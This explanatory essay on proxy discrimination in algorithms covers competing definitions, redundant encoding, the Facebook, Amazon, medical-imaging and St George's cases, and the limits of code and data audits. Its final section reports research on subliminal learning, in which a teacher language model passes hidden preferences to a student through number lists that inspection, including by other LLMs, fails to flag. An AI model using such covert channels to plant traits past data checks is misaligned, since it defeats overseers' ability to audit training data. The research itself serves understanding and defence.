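A warehouse job that involves heavy lifting might require a strength test. If 80% of men and 20% of women pass, and equal numbers of each apply, the test's association with sex is 0.16, the same as between district and race at Bank B. Because the measure is the same in both cases, Datta and colleagues would rely on a person to judge that the test is acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues use a separate label, "resolving variable", for something that the attribute affects in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, and strength could qualify. Prince and Schwarcz would not count the test as a proxy, because strength predicts who can do the lifting among women and among men.

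If the employer skipped the test and just hired men, sex would be a proxy for strength. This reverses the usual relationship, and it is the case that concerned Hellman (1998). *Two Types of Discrimination* defines proxy discrimination as selecting one group in order to reach another, as when a law firm hires from the top tenth of a class to find effective lawyers. A protected attribute can be used in the same way as class rank. The two relationships can also form a chain. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a job for which height matters, and a model that has data on neither height nor sex. The model might use applicants' Netflix viewing as a proxy for sex, because sex predicts height. Giving the model everyone's height could end this, which is why they expect better data to reduce some kinds of proxy discrimination. More data would not help where the protected attribute itself causes the outcome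 being predicted, as with the gene for Huntington's disease.

The last case is a combination of features that each look harmless alone. Knowing only that someone speaks Portuguese at home, or only that they live in Germany, is little help in predicting whether they are an immigrant, but knowing both helps a lot. In the extreme case, two yes-or-no features are each uncorrelated with the protected attribute, yet people belong to the protected group exactly when their two answers differ.

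Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, extend the idea of a proxy as part of a computation to models that add up weighted features. A part may include any fraction of each term in the sum. In their example, one term has a lot of influence but too little association with the attribute, and another has a strong association but too little influence. Seven-tenths of the first term plus all of the second passes both thresholds, so the model contains a proxy although neither feature is one. They also give an algorithm that searches a model for such combinations. The intervention test can handle a combination too, but someone has to identify and label it first. Under the usefulness test, a combination, like a single feature, is a proxy if it predicts the outcome because it reveals the attribute.

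| Case | Datta and colleagues | Kilbertus and colleagues | Prince and Schwarcz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Postcode and race | Yes, if the model groups postcodes along racial lines | Yes, if someone labels postcode a proxy and moving would change the predictions | Yes, if postcode is useful partly because it tracks race |
| Employment gaps and disability | Probably not, as the association is too weak | Yes, if someone labels gaps a proxy and removing them would change the predictions | Only if gaps are useful partly because they track disability |
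| Strength test and sex | Possibly proxy use, but probably acceptable | No, if strength is a resolving variable | No |
| Combination of features | Yes, if a part of the model computes it and it matters enough | Only if someone has labelled the combination | Yes, if it is useful because it reveals the attribute |

### Does the word accuse everything?

Almost any two facts about people are somewhat correlated, so an auditor who looks long enough can find that nearly every feature is a proxy for some protected attribute. Tschantz calls this proxy fishing. The auditor can choose the population, the measure of correlation and which other features to hold fixed, and with enough subgroups some correlations will appear by chance. Tschantz concludes that anyone trying to define proxy discrimination precisely and eliminate it must either adopt an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all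 classification. On this view, "proxy discrimination" is useful for naming a group of related concerns but not for deciding which features to ban.

A feature that reveals most people's race deserves more attention than one that slightly improves a guess. This helps an auditor decide where to start, but there is no natural cutoff, and the strength test scored as high as Bank B's district. Counting a feature as a proxy only if the model uses it also helps, since that clears Bank A. But this condition clears few features under some training methods, which give a little weight to nearly every feature they receive.

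Neither reply covers another example in Tschantz, a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia and relies heavily on a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The allele is strongly associated with race, but it would be odd to call the genetic test a proxy for race, which has much less to do with the disease than the allele does. Under the usefulness test, it correctly doesn't count as a proxy, because the allele predicts the disease in people of any race. Under the other definitions, somebody has to say that the use is justified. Datta and colleagues leave this to a human judge, Kilbertus and colleagues to the choice of labels, and Yeom and colleagues to a list of exempt inputs that a business has good reason to use.

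In her 2025 paper, Hellman argues that we use the word "proxy" to make a judgement of this kind. She thinks that statistical, historical and intentional accounts each describe a real way in which people use the word, and that no fact about proxies can settle which is correct. The useful question is whether we should treat the feature as if it were the protected attribute. The answer depends on what discrimination is. If it means acting for a certain reason, a learned model will almost never use proxies, because software has no reasons and people rarely instruct it to look for stand-ins. If it means making a decision that the attribute helped cause, learned models can use proxies. The answer also depends on why the law protects some attributes and not others, which people dispute just as much.

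The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson thinks that whether a feature is a proxy is a matter of fact. On her account, as Hellman describes it, a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with discrimination against the group. No present-day correlation is necessary. This account fits postcodes in a city with a history of segregation well, but it fits poorly with membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease, who might seek each other out even if society had never discriminated against them. Hellman also notes that Johnson identifies proxies partly by whether a case feels morally dubious, which suggests that the account is not purely factual.

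Hellman's approach avoids some arguments about where a protected attribute ends. An employer who refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair needs the same strong justification whether wheelchair use is called a proxy for disability or a part of it. Calling something a proxy in this sense means that anyone who bases a decision on it must justify doing so as they would for the protected attribute itself, not that using it is wrong.

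## Why leaving out race or sex does not remove it

An organisation that wants its model to ignore race or sex can leave that attribute out of the inputs, an approach researchers call blindness. This often achieves little because the remaining features contain enough information to recover the attribute, a problem called redundant encoding.

Suppose a company has records on 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, all equally qualified. In group A, 90% live in the north of the city and the rest in the south. In group B, 10% live in the north and the rest in the south. Past managers hired 50% of group A and 25% of group B, without considering where anyone lived. The company trains a model on these decisions, with each applicant's district as the only input.

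In the north, the managers hired 450 of the 900 applicants from group A and 25 of the 100 from group B, or 47.5% overall. In the south, they hired 50 of the 100 from group A and 225 of the 900 from group B, or 27.5% overall. The model isn't given the applicants' group, so it learns the overall rate for each region. If the company accepts everyone with a predicted chance of at least 40%, it accepts every applicant from the north and none from the south, which is 90% of group A and 10% of group B. Group A's acceptance rate is then nine times group B's, up from twice under the managers.

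The cut-off widens the gap because it turns a moderate difference between the districts into a yes for one and a no for the other. The average prediction is 45.5% for group A and 29.5% for group B, so if the company instead decided by lottery with those chances, the gap would shrink from 25 percentage points to 16.

### Why training picks up the district

District helps the model reduce its errors, even though nobody told it to look for group membership. Without any features, the best the model can do is predict 37.5% for everyone, which gives an average squared error of 0.2344. Adding district lowers the error to 0.2244. Adding group instead would lower it to 0.2188, so district provides 64% of the improvement that group would.

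This happens because the label depends on the group. If the managers had hired 37.5% of each group, the hiring rate would be the same in both districts and training would give district no weight. But if the label depends on a protected attribute, any feature that carries information about the attribute will reduce the error, unless the other features already account for the difference. *On the Direction of Discrimination* (2018) describes the resulting disparity as a by-product of minimising error.

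Many features that each reveal little about a person's race or sex can together reveal it accurately. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visiting Pinterest, which at the time of writing was slightly correlated with being female in the United States. A browsing history contains many such clues. Suppose that each feature follows a bell curve, that its average differs between two equally large groups by a fifth of a standard deviation, and that the features are unrelated within each group. One feature is then enough to identify a person's group correctly 54% of the time. Accuracy rises to 69% with 25 features, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400. Real features carry overlapping information, so accuracy grows more slowly, but models often use hundreds of them.

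### A test for leakage

Anyone whose data includes the protected attribute can check for redundant encoding. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposes training a second model to predict the attribute from the other features. If it predicts well, those features contain information about the attribute. Ceccon and colleagues later used the same method to measure the strength of proxies.

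They measure this with the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates for the two groups. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing at random. Plain accuracy would be misleading if one group were small. A model that assigned everyone to a group making up 95% of the population would be right 95% of the time, but its balanced error rate would be 50%. In the district example, guessing A for everyone in the north and B for everyone in the south gives a balanced error rate of 10%.

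To decide how much leakage is too much, Feldman and colleagues use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment regulators. Under this rule, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. Any hiring rule can double as a guess about group membership, if we guess A for everyone it accepts and B for everyone it rejects. If it accepts a share α of group A and a share β of group B, the balanced error rate of that guess is (1 + β − α)/2. A hiring rule on the borderline has α = 1.25β, which gives

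1/2 − β/8.

A hiring rule that violates the four-fifths rule therefore also predicts group membership, with a balanced error rate below this limit. If even the best possible predictor's error rate is above the limit, no hiring rule that uses these features and accepts at least a share β of group B can violate the four-fifths rule. For β = 25%, the limit is 46.9%, so a violation is possible even when the features predict group membership only slightly better than chance.

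If a dataset passes the test, any model trained on it is safe, and nobody has to read the code. A dataset that fails might still produce a harmless model, as Bank A's did because the model ignored district. The test also depends on the second model, because a weak one can miss a pattern that a stronger one would find. If a company accepts very few people from group B, the limit is so close to 50% that almost no dataset will pass.

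### Facebook's blind audiences

Outsiders can seldom compare a real system with and without its protected attributes. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues could do so in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) because of a lawsuit. Facebook had a tool called Lookalike Audiences, which took an advertiser's list of people and found other users who resembled them. To settle a housing discrimination case, Facebook built a second version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job advertisements. This version did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school, ZIP code or the "interested in" field, so it left out several obvious proxies as well as protected attributes.

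The researchers made lists of 10,000 voters from public records, chosen by sex, age or race, and gave the same lists to both tools. For sex and age, they ran the same advertisement for both audiences in each pair and used Facebook's figures on who saw it. Facebook did not report race, so the researchers estimated what share of a much larger list of Black or white North Carolina voters was in each audience.

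| List uploaded | Measure | Ordinary tool | Blind tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All women | Women among those who saw the advertisement | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| All Black voters | Share of the large Black list included | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| All Black voters | Share of the large white list included | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| All white voters | Share of the large Black list included | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| All white voters | Share of the large white list included | 42.0% | 35.8% |

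Using the blind tool made only a small difference for sex and age. For race, the blind tool was no less skewed in the run shown here, but it was slightly less skewed when the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 lists for each race. The results for race are less certain because most people in the audiences were on neither of the large lists.

Facebook used a separate system to choose which members of an audience saw an advertisement, and that system could add its own skew. But it seems to have favoured men, since about 70% of viewers were male when an ordinary audience was built from a half-male list, so it can't explain why the blind tool's audience was 91% female.

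Sapiezynski and colleagues also acted as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff. They uploaded a list of Facebook's own employees to the blind tool and ran a job advertisement. Men made up 88% of the people who saw it, compared with 54% for a list of random Americans. The researchers thought the tool was working as designed, finding people who behaved like those on the list. In 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to retire the tool in a settlement with the US Justice Department.

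### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon had a similar problem with text. Reuters reported in 2018, citing people familiar with the project, that Amazon had started building models in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon trained the models on résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models gave lower ratings to résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and to résumés from graduates of two women's colleges.

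Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to these terms, but it couldn't be sure that they wouldn't find other ways to sort applicants by sex. The models recognised about 50,000 terms. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés and which a reviewer would be unlikely to put on a list of proxies for sex. (Names and dialect can give language models similar cues.)

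Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. According to Reuters, bias was one reason, and another was that the models often recommended unqualified people. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

### Race in medical images

An X-ray has no field for race, and radiologists have generally believed that they can't tell a patient's race from one. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random person outside it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They also performed well on images from hospitals that had supplied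 none of the training data.

The researchers tried to find out how the models predicted race from the images. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The models could still predict race after the researchers removed information about bone density or added noise to the images. When they divided chest X-rays into nine squares, most single squares worked almost as well as the whole image.

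These models were trained to predict race, whereas a diagnostic model is not. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), therefore took a model trained to detect disease, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.86. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* (2024) did something similar with models trained to measure breast density and reported AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83, compared with 0.95 for a model trained to predict race from the start.

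This shows that the information is available inside a diagnostic model, but not that the model uses it for diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, point to earlier work in which diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as a model trained on ordinary photographs. If training on disease had taught the models to rely on race, we would expect them to encode it more strongly. But MIT News (2024) reports research in which the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. We would expect this pattern if models used race as a shortcut, but it is only a correlation. Sutariya and Petersen note that differences in missed diagnoses tend to disappear after researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

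Later studies suggest that much of the racial information comes from how the scan was taken and the mix of patients, rather than from racial differences in anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen cite one study that recovered race from the distribution of grey levels in an X-ray, without information about shapes, and another that found that the patient's position was a major clue. *RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays of White and Asian patients, also concluded that non-biological factors explain most of the models' success. In heart MRI scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) found the strongest signals outside the heart, in fat under the skin and in flaws in the image.

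Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, could not predict race from ultrasound videos of the heart with the high accuracy found for X-rays. Their models predicted sex at another hospital with an AUC of 0.85, but race with only 0.63 to 0.71. When they varied how closely race lined up with age or sex in the training data, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. A model can therefore predict race by recognising something else that differs between the racial groups in its data. Ultrasound is a different kind of image, so this doesn't contradict the results for X-rays.

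A diagnostic model that isn't given a patient's race could use it just as easily whether it inferred race from the patient's anatomy or from the patient's position. But the source of the clue does affect how easy the clue is to remove.

### Deleting the proxies too

In the district example, deleting the proxy works because the model then predicts 37.5% for everyone. It becomes worse at predicting the managers' decisions, but the company loses nothing of value, because the applicants are equally qualified and district only helped predict the managers' favouritism.

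A proxy usually also contains information the organisation has good reason to want. Feldman and colleagues tried to keep this information by adjusting features instead of deleting them. Their method gives people the same value if they have the same rank within their own group. In their invented example, women average 550 on a test and men 400, and the women's scores are more spread out. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 have the same rank within their groups, so both receive 625.

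Removing the differences between groups from a dataset can make predictions less accurate, by an amount that depends heavily on the data. On a dataset about income, removing the differences between men and women lowered balanced accuracy (100% minus the balanced error rate in predicting the label) from about 74% to 72%. On a German credit dataset, removing the differences between younger and older people lowered it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. These drops are hard to interpret because balanced accuracy is calculated as if the recorded labels were correct, so some of the lost accuracy may have been accuracy at predicting past discrimination.

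*Fair Adversarial Networks* (2020) points out that adjusting or deleting features one by one can also miss an attribute that only a combination of features reveals. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs to check and 161,700 sets of three. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that predicts income from DNA. Its model would probably work better than chance, because DNA reveals ancestry and ancestry is correlated with income in countries such as the United States. Deleting a few genetic markers would not remove the information about ancestry, which is spread across the genome.

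Sutariya and Petersen tried two ways of removing the area around the lungs from X-rays. Cropping the image to a box around the lungs reduced the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 on another hospital's images and barely affected the detection of disease. Blanking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them reduced the AUC for race to 0.57, but it also reduced the AUC for disease from 0.74 to 0.70. On images from the hospital that supplied the training data, neither method changed the AUC for race much. Even the 0.62 on unaltered images is far below the 0.86 in *Reading Race*, perhaps partly because Sutariya and Petersen used only one frontal image per patient, though the studies differ in other ways too.

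### When including the attribute narrows a gap

A model that receives the protected attribute can sometimes correct for bias in the other features. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of college applications with letters from teachers. Suppose teachers rate Black students 10 points lower than equally able white students. A model that doesn't receive race has to treat a rating of 70 the same for everyone, so it underestimates the Black students and overestimates the white ones. A model that receives race, and is trained on later college grades, can learn that a 70 for a Black student means the same as an 80 for a white student.

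In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues describe a different case, in which the most talented students in one group tend to study engineering and those in another tend to study finance. An employer that ignores group membership and prefers whichever subject best indicates talent in the majority will pick the wrong people from the minority. A model that is given group membership can learn what each subject indicates in each group.

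Using data on American college students, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan found in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that including race in the prediction could raise both the performance of the students admitted and the share of them who were Black. They recommend making the most accurate prediction possible and then dealing with fairness in how the organisation uses it, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group.

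In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 models for chest X-rays at two hospitals. None of the models received race. At each hospital, they were about equally good at ranking patients with a condition above patients without it, whatever the patients' race. But with the same cut-off for everyone, the rate of false alarms differed significantly between racial groups in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition. Training on racially balanced data did not change the pattern. The researchers suggest examining the cut-off for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test whether changing the cut-offs would solve the problem. A hospital can examine cut-offs by racial group only if it knows its patients' race.

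All of this assumes the label is sound. If the company in the district example gave its model each applicant's group, the model would predict 50% for group A and 25% for group B. With the same 40% cut-off, the company would accept everyone from group A and nobody from group B.

### The case for blindness

The blind model in that example accepted 10% of group B, which is bad but better than none. Facebook's blind tool also slightly reduced the skew by sex. Leaving out race or sex is therefore a useful precaution when an organisation doesn't know whether its labels are biased, which is often the case. It removes the most direct way for the model to copy past discrimination, though indirect ways remain.

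Blindness also rules out open use of the attribute and is easy to verify. Tschantz notes that an inspector can check whether a protected attribute is among the inputs by examining what data an organisation collects and uses. It is much harder to check a company's claim that its model uses race only to correct for biased letters. The inspector would need data on later outcomes and would have to agree with the company on which outcomes fairly measure ability. A dishonest company could also use permission to correct for race as cover for excluding people.

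Kleinberg and colleagues would address this by regulating the people who build the model. If companies had to keep their training data and justify the outcome they chose to predict, regulators could more readily let the model use race as an input. This is reasonable where such rules exist and someone enforces them, but without them, a simple ban on using the attribute is easier to enforce.

Leaving out race or sex works best when a model uses only a few features. Barocas and colleagues say that if those features are carefully chosen and roughly independent of each other, they may not encode the protected attribute well. Even then, they warn, leaving it out can do harm, for example if the right medication differs by race because race is correlated with an underlying cause. Checking the list of inputs is also of little use for X-rays or résumés, where the attribute is not a separate input.

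An organisation can keep race out of a model and still record it, storing it separately and using it only for testing. Feldman and colleagues' leakage test requires each person's group, and so does any comparison of hiring rates or false alarms between groups.

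## Whether bias can be read from the code or the data

A list of inputs shows whether a model receives race or sex, but not whether it has inferred them from other features. An inspector could also ask for the source code, and legal scholars have long called for such transparency. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) reply in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

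The argument that code can't show bias has four premises:

1. The code of a learning system sets out how the system learns, not the rule it has learned.
2. The rule is in the weights, and there are too many of them to read.
3. No general method can work out from a program's text what the program will do.
4. Unequal effects depend on the population as well as the rule, and the population is not in the code.

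The premise about populations holds up best. The premise about general methods sounds the most final but matters least in practice.

### What a reader of code can find

Kleinberg and colleagues call the learning procedure the "trainer" and the rule it produces the "screener". The two example banks had the same trainer but different screeners, so someone who asks one bank for "its algorithm" may receive only the trainer, which is identical to the other bank's.

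Computer scientists examine programs either by studying the code without running it (static analysis) or by running the program and observing what it does (dynamic analysis). According to Kroll and colleagues, static analysis can establish what data a program takes in, what kinds of output it can produce, and where it treats some inputs differently from others.

Reading the code can answer some questions about discrimination. Suppose an employer collects applicants' sex for its statistics but promises not to use it for screening. A reviewer can trace where the program sends that information and confirm that the screening step never receives it. The reviewer can also find the screening cut-off and the outcome the model learned to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues call knowing that outcome a luxury, because when a manager does the hiring, investigators have to guess what the manager was looking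 for in a salesperson.

People who read code often miss problems in it. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that exposed much of the internet. It came from a common programming error in code that anyone could read, yet it went unnoticed for two years, and even the best commercial tools for finding such errors missed it. Deliberate tricks can be harder to spot. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write code that looks innocent but does something malicious, such as miscounting votes. The same line of code can also behave differently depending on which version of other software is installed on the computer.

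Disclosure also has drawbacks. Tax cheats could avoid an audit if they knew how the tax agency chose whom to audit, and a lender that published its data would expose its customers' finances. An applicant who reads a published rule still can't be sure that the lender used it in their case.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In one British case, the bias was written into the program. St George's, a medical school in London, received far more applications than it could easily handle. Its vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, hoped to save time and make selection more consistent by having a program choose whom to interview. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues assessed applications and wrote the program to mimic them. By 1979, its gradings matched the selection panel's 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982, it did all the initial selection.

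The application form had no question about race, so the program used surname and place of birth to classify each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reported that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. That is at most about 3% of applicants, or about 2.4% if there were 2,500, the number IEEE Spectrum gives.

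Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The Commission published its findings in February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to a parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard (*St. George's medical school*, 1988).

The Commission found evidence of bias in the program but not in the make-up of the student body. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. The school seemed to be doing unusually well if judged by its students. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, explains that 37% of the non-Caucasian entrants got their places through clearing, a late round in which universities fill their remaining places, compared with 11% of the Caucasian entrants. Comparing interview rates by race could have revealed the problem, but nobody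 had recorded applicants' race. The Commission recommended adding a question about it to the national application form.

So bias can be visible in code, but somebody has to read the code and act on what they find. The program had done all the initial selection for about four years before the lecturers complained. Lowry and Macpherson write that many of the staff did not know what it contained, and that those who did know failed to report the bias. IEEE Spectrum adds that an internal review had noticed the rules, but that Franglen assured his colleagues that the rules came from past admissions data and would have little effect. According to Younge, however, the school said it had not known about the racial element.

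Franglen adjusted a rule by hand until it reproduced past decisions, which is close to what training does automatically. But he wrote the result as explicit penalties that a colleague could recognise. If the school had trained a model on the same decisions, the code would have contained no penalty for a foreign name, and a reviewer would have had to look for one in the weights.

### Models small enough to read

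The weights are easy to inspect when there are only three, as at Bank B. A decision tree with at most five yes-or-no questions per applicant has at most 32 endings, which all fit on a page.

The legal scholar Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue that the criminal justice system should use models that people can read, which they call "glass box" models. They reject the common assumption that such models must be less accurate. Their argument is most convincing for records with a modest number of meaningful features, such as age and past convictions. It is harder to apply to photographs or text, where a single pixel or word means little on its own.

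Readers can also misunderstand a small model. In the earlier example about savings, adding 0.2 to the score of everyone in the East only cancelled an indirect penalty. A reader who looked only at that weight would think the model favoured easterners. When features are correlated, a reader can't interpret one weight without looking at the others and knowing something about how the features are related.

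A language model, at the other extreme, has billions of weights. Reading a billion of them at one per second, without sleeping, would take almost 32 years, and no weight has a label such as "penalty for foreign names".

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Kleinberg and colleagues say that working out what an algorithm will do from its code is "a mathematical impossibility" and that the only way to know is to run it. This is a stronger claim than saying that a model has too many weights to read.

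The claim draws on the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

Bias between districts is one such property. Suppose a checker could correctly determine, for any program, whether it ever gives different answers to two applicants who differ only in district. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, applies Bank B's rule to the applicant. If P finishes, the new program treats the two districts differently. If P runs forever, the new program never answers anyone, so it never gives two applicants different answers. Running the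 checker on the new program would therefore reveal whether P finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every P, so the checker can't exist.

But this proof applies only to a checker that must work on every program, including those that may never stop. A finished scoring model usually does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If it can receive only a limited number of inputs, somebody could in principle try them all. With the four income levels and two districts in the banks' files, that means eight cases. Kroll and colleagues describe model checking, a method used mostly for computer hardware, which does this kind of exhaustive search. They also note that testing can establish useful facts about restricted classes of programs, despite Rice's theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent anyone from checking the kind of model Kleinberg and colleagues mainly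 discuss, a fixed rule that turns an applicant's characteristics into a prediction.

Testing every possible input is impractical for a model with many features. A model with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion possible inputs, which a computer could test in 18 minutes at a million a second. With 100 such features, a computer testing a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Computer scientists call this growth in the number of inputs combinatorial explosion.

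An analyst can sometimes avoid testing every case by combining static and dynamic analysis. If the code shows that a program treats a whole class of inputs alike, one test covers the class. A decision tree with 32 endings needs at most 32 tests, even if the bank holds a hundred facts about each applicant. In a simple weighted score, a weight of exactly zero on district proves that the score never uses district directly. These shortcuts help less when a model adds up the results of hundreds of trees, and they help little with a large language model.

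Kleinberg and colleagues mainly conclude that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved, because investigators can examine its training data and test how its output would change if an applicant's details were different. Neither is possible with a human manager. This conclusion doesn't rely on the impossibility claim. They add that algorithms offer this advantage only if the law makes organisations keep the model and its data, and that without such rules discrimination could become even harder to detect.

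### The population is not in the code

Even someone who understood every weight in a model could not tell from the weights alone how it affects different groups. The table shows the results of applying the two banks' rules, unchanged, to four imaginary towns. In each town, the districts are the same size and half of the applicants belong to a racial minority. "Same incomes" means that applicants of both races are spread evenly over the four income levels in the banks' files. In the last town, the minority is poorer: 40% have incomes of 20,000, 30% have 30,000, 20% have 40,000 and 10% have 50,000.

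| Town | Bank A approves, majority | Bank A approves, minority | Bank B approves, majority | Bank B approves, minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-fifths of the minority live in the East; same incomes | 50% | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| Half of each group lives in each district; same incomes | 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Four-fifths of the minority live in the West; same incomes | 50% | 50% | 30% | 45% |
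| Half of each group lives in each district; minority poorer | 50% | 30% | 37.5% | 20% |

Bank B's penalty on the East can hurt the minority, hurt the majority or affect both races equally, depending on where people live. Bank A's rule looks harmless, but in the last town it approves the minority far less often. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that such a gap may come from differences outside the rule, such as one group having gone to schools with fewer resources. Knowing the rule doesn't settle whether the law should then hold the bank responsible.

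Reviewing the decision in one's own case is a poor way to discover discrimination because, as Kroll and colleagues note, people can examine nondiscrimination only by looking across individuals. A rejected applicant who receives a full and honest account of the calculation will learn that their income was too low, but not how often the bank turns down people of their race.

This is the strongest of the four premises, but it concerns unequal effects, not unequal treatment. The St George's program contained a penalty for foreign names regardless of who applied that year. A reviewer could see the penalty without statistics about applicants, and needed them only to estimate how many people it had kept from an interview.

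### Opacity as a choice

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, objects to the idea that some systems are impossible to understand. People chose to build the system that way and decided it was good enough to use. They must have had reasons, which an outsider can ask for. Aircraft software is very complex, but its makers can give strong guarantees of safety because they decide in advance which properties must always hold and design the software around them. Kroll thinks designers can get around the limits from the theory of computation in the same way, by building systems that are easy to check. He considers it malpractice for an organisation to use technology that is inadequate for its purpose.

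One of his examples is a lender whose model learns that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and are more creditworthy. The correlation may be strong, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could dress up to fool the model. A careful review should reject it, and reviewers could do so from the list of features without reading any weights.

Kroll is right that "nobody can understand it" is a poor excuse for an organisation that chose the system. But good records of how a system was designed don't always reveal its bias. The maker of the hospital software could have documented every choice without revealing that cost understated Black patients' illness. Kroll would probably agree, since he wants organisations to test their systems against real-world outcomes and doubts that explaining individual decisions reveals unfairness between groups. His argument therefore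 supports demanding evidence from developers more than it supports reading code.

### Reading the training data

If the rule comes from the data, an inspector could try reading the data instead of the code. This works for Bank B, whose file contains two applicants with incomes of 40,000, one approved and one refused. With a million records, the inspector could use statistics to make the same comparison, provided the records include people's race or something that reveals it. At St George's, the inspector would have had to guess race from names, as the program did.

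A model's bias may also differ in size from the bias in its training records, as with the company whose model widened its managers' preference for group A, or be in the opposite direction, as can happen in Cowgill's theory of recruitment. Someone who read only the data would misjudge the model in both cases.

Still, in both of these cases an inspector could find the bias in the records. Recent experiments suggest that a language model can learn a preference from data that seem unrelated to it.

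### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in 2026. In the experiments, a model called the teacher writes the training data for another model, the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure, which they largely followed in their own experiments:

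1. Researchers instruct the teacher to love a particular animal, such as cats.
2. With that instruction in place, they ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
4. They train the student on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

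After this training, the student often names cats much more than before. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 lists for each student and asked 50 questions, 100 times each.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. This change could have a meaningful cause, for instance if the teacher wrote more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. It could also come from accidental connections among the weights that have nothing to do with cats. A student that starts with the same weights as the teacher has the same accidental connections, so training it to reproduce the numbers will also push it towards cats. A student with different weights would have different connections, so the same numbers might not push it towards cats.

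To test this, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. Noise should have weakened the effect if meaningful associations carried the preference, so this is good evidence that accidental connections matter, though it doesn't rule out a contribution from meaningful ones.

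Reading the lists does not reveal the preference. Cloud and colleagues tried several methods, including asking other language models to judge the data, and none of them identified it. Hadley and Gultepe had some success with gradients, which measure how each piece of training data would change the weights. Their method found a signal when they had created the teacher's preference by altering its internal activity directly. That is still an examination of the data, but it requires the model as well. (Others have looked at the student after training, including Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, who identified nearly every student's trait from its weights.)

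Even someone who knew the teacher's instruction might not predict its effect on the student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training changed the probability of 30 possible answers in each of several categories, including colours, animals and cities. A teacher instructed to prefer emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 comparisons, some other answer gained more than the one in the teacher's instruction.

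### How general is the effect?

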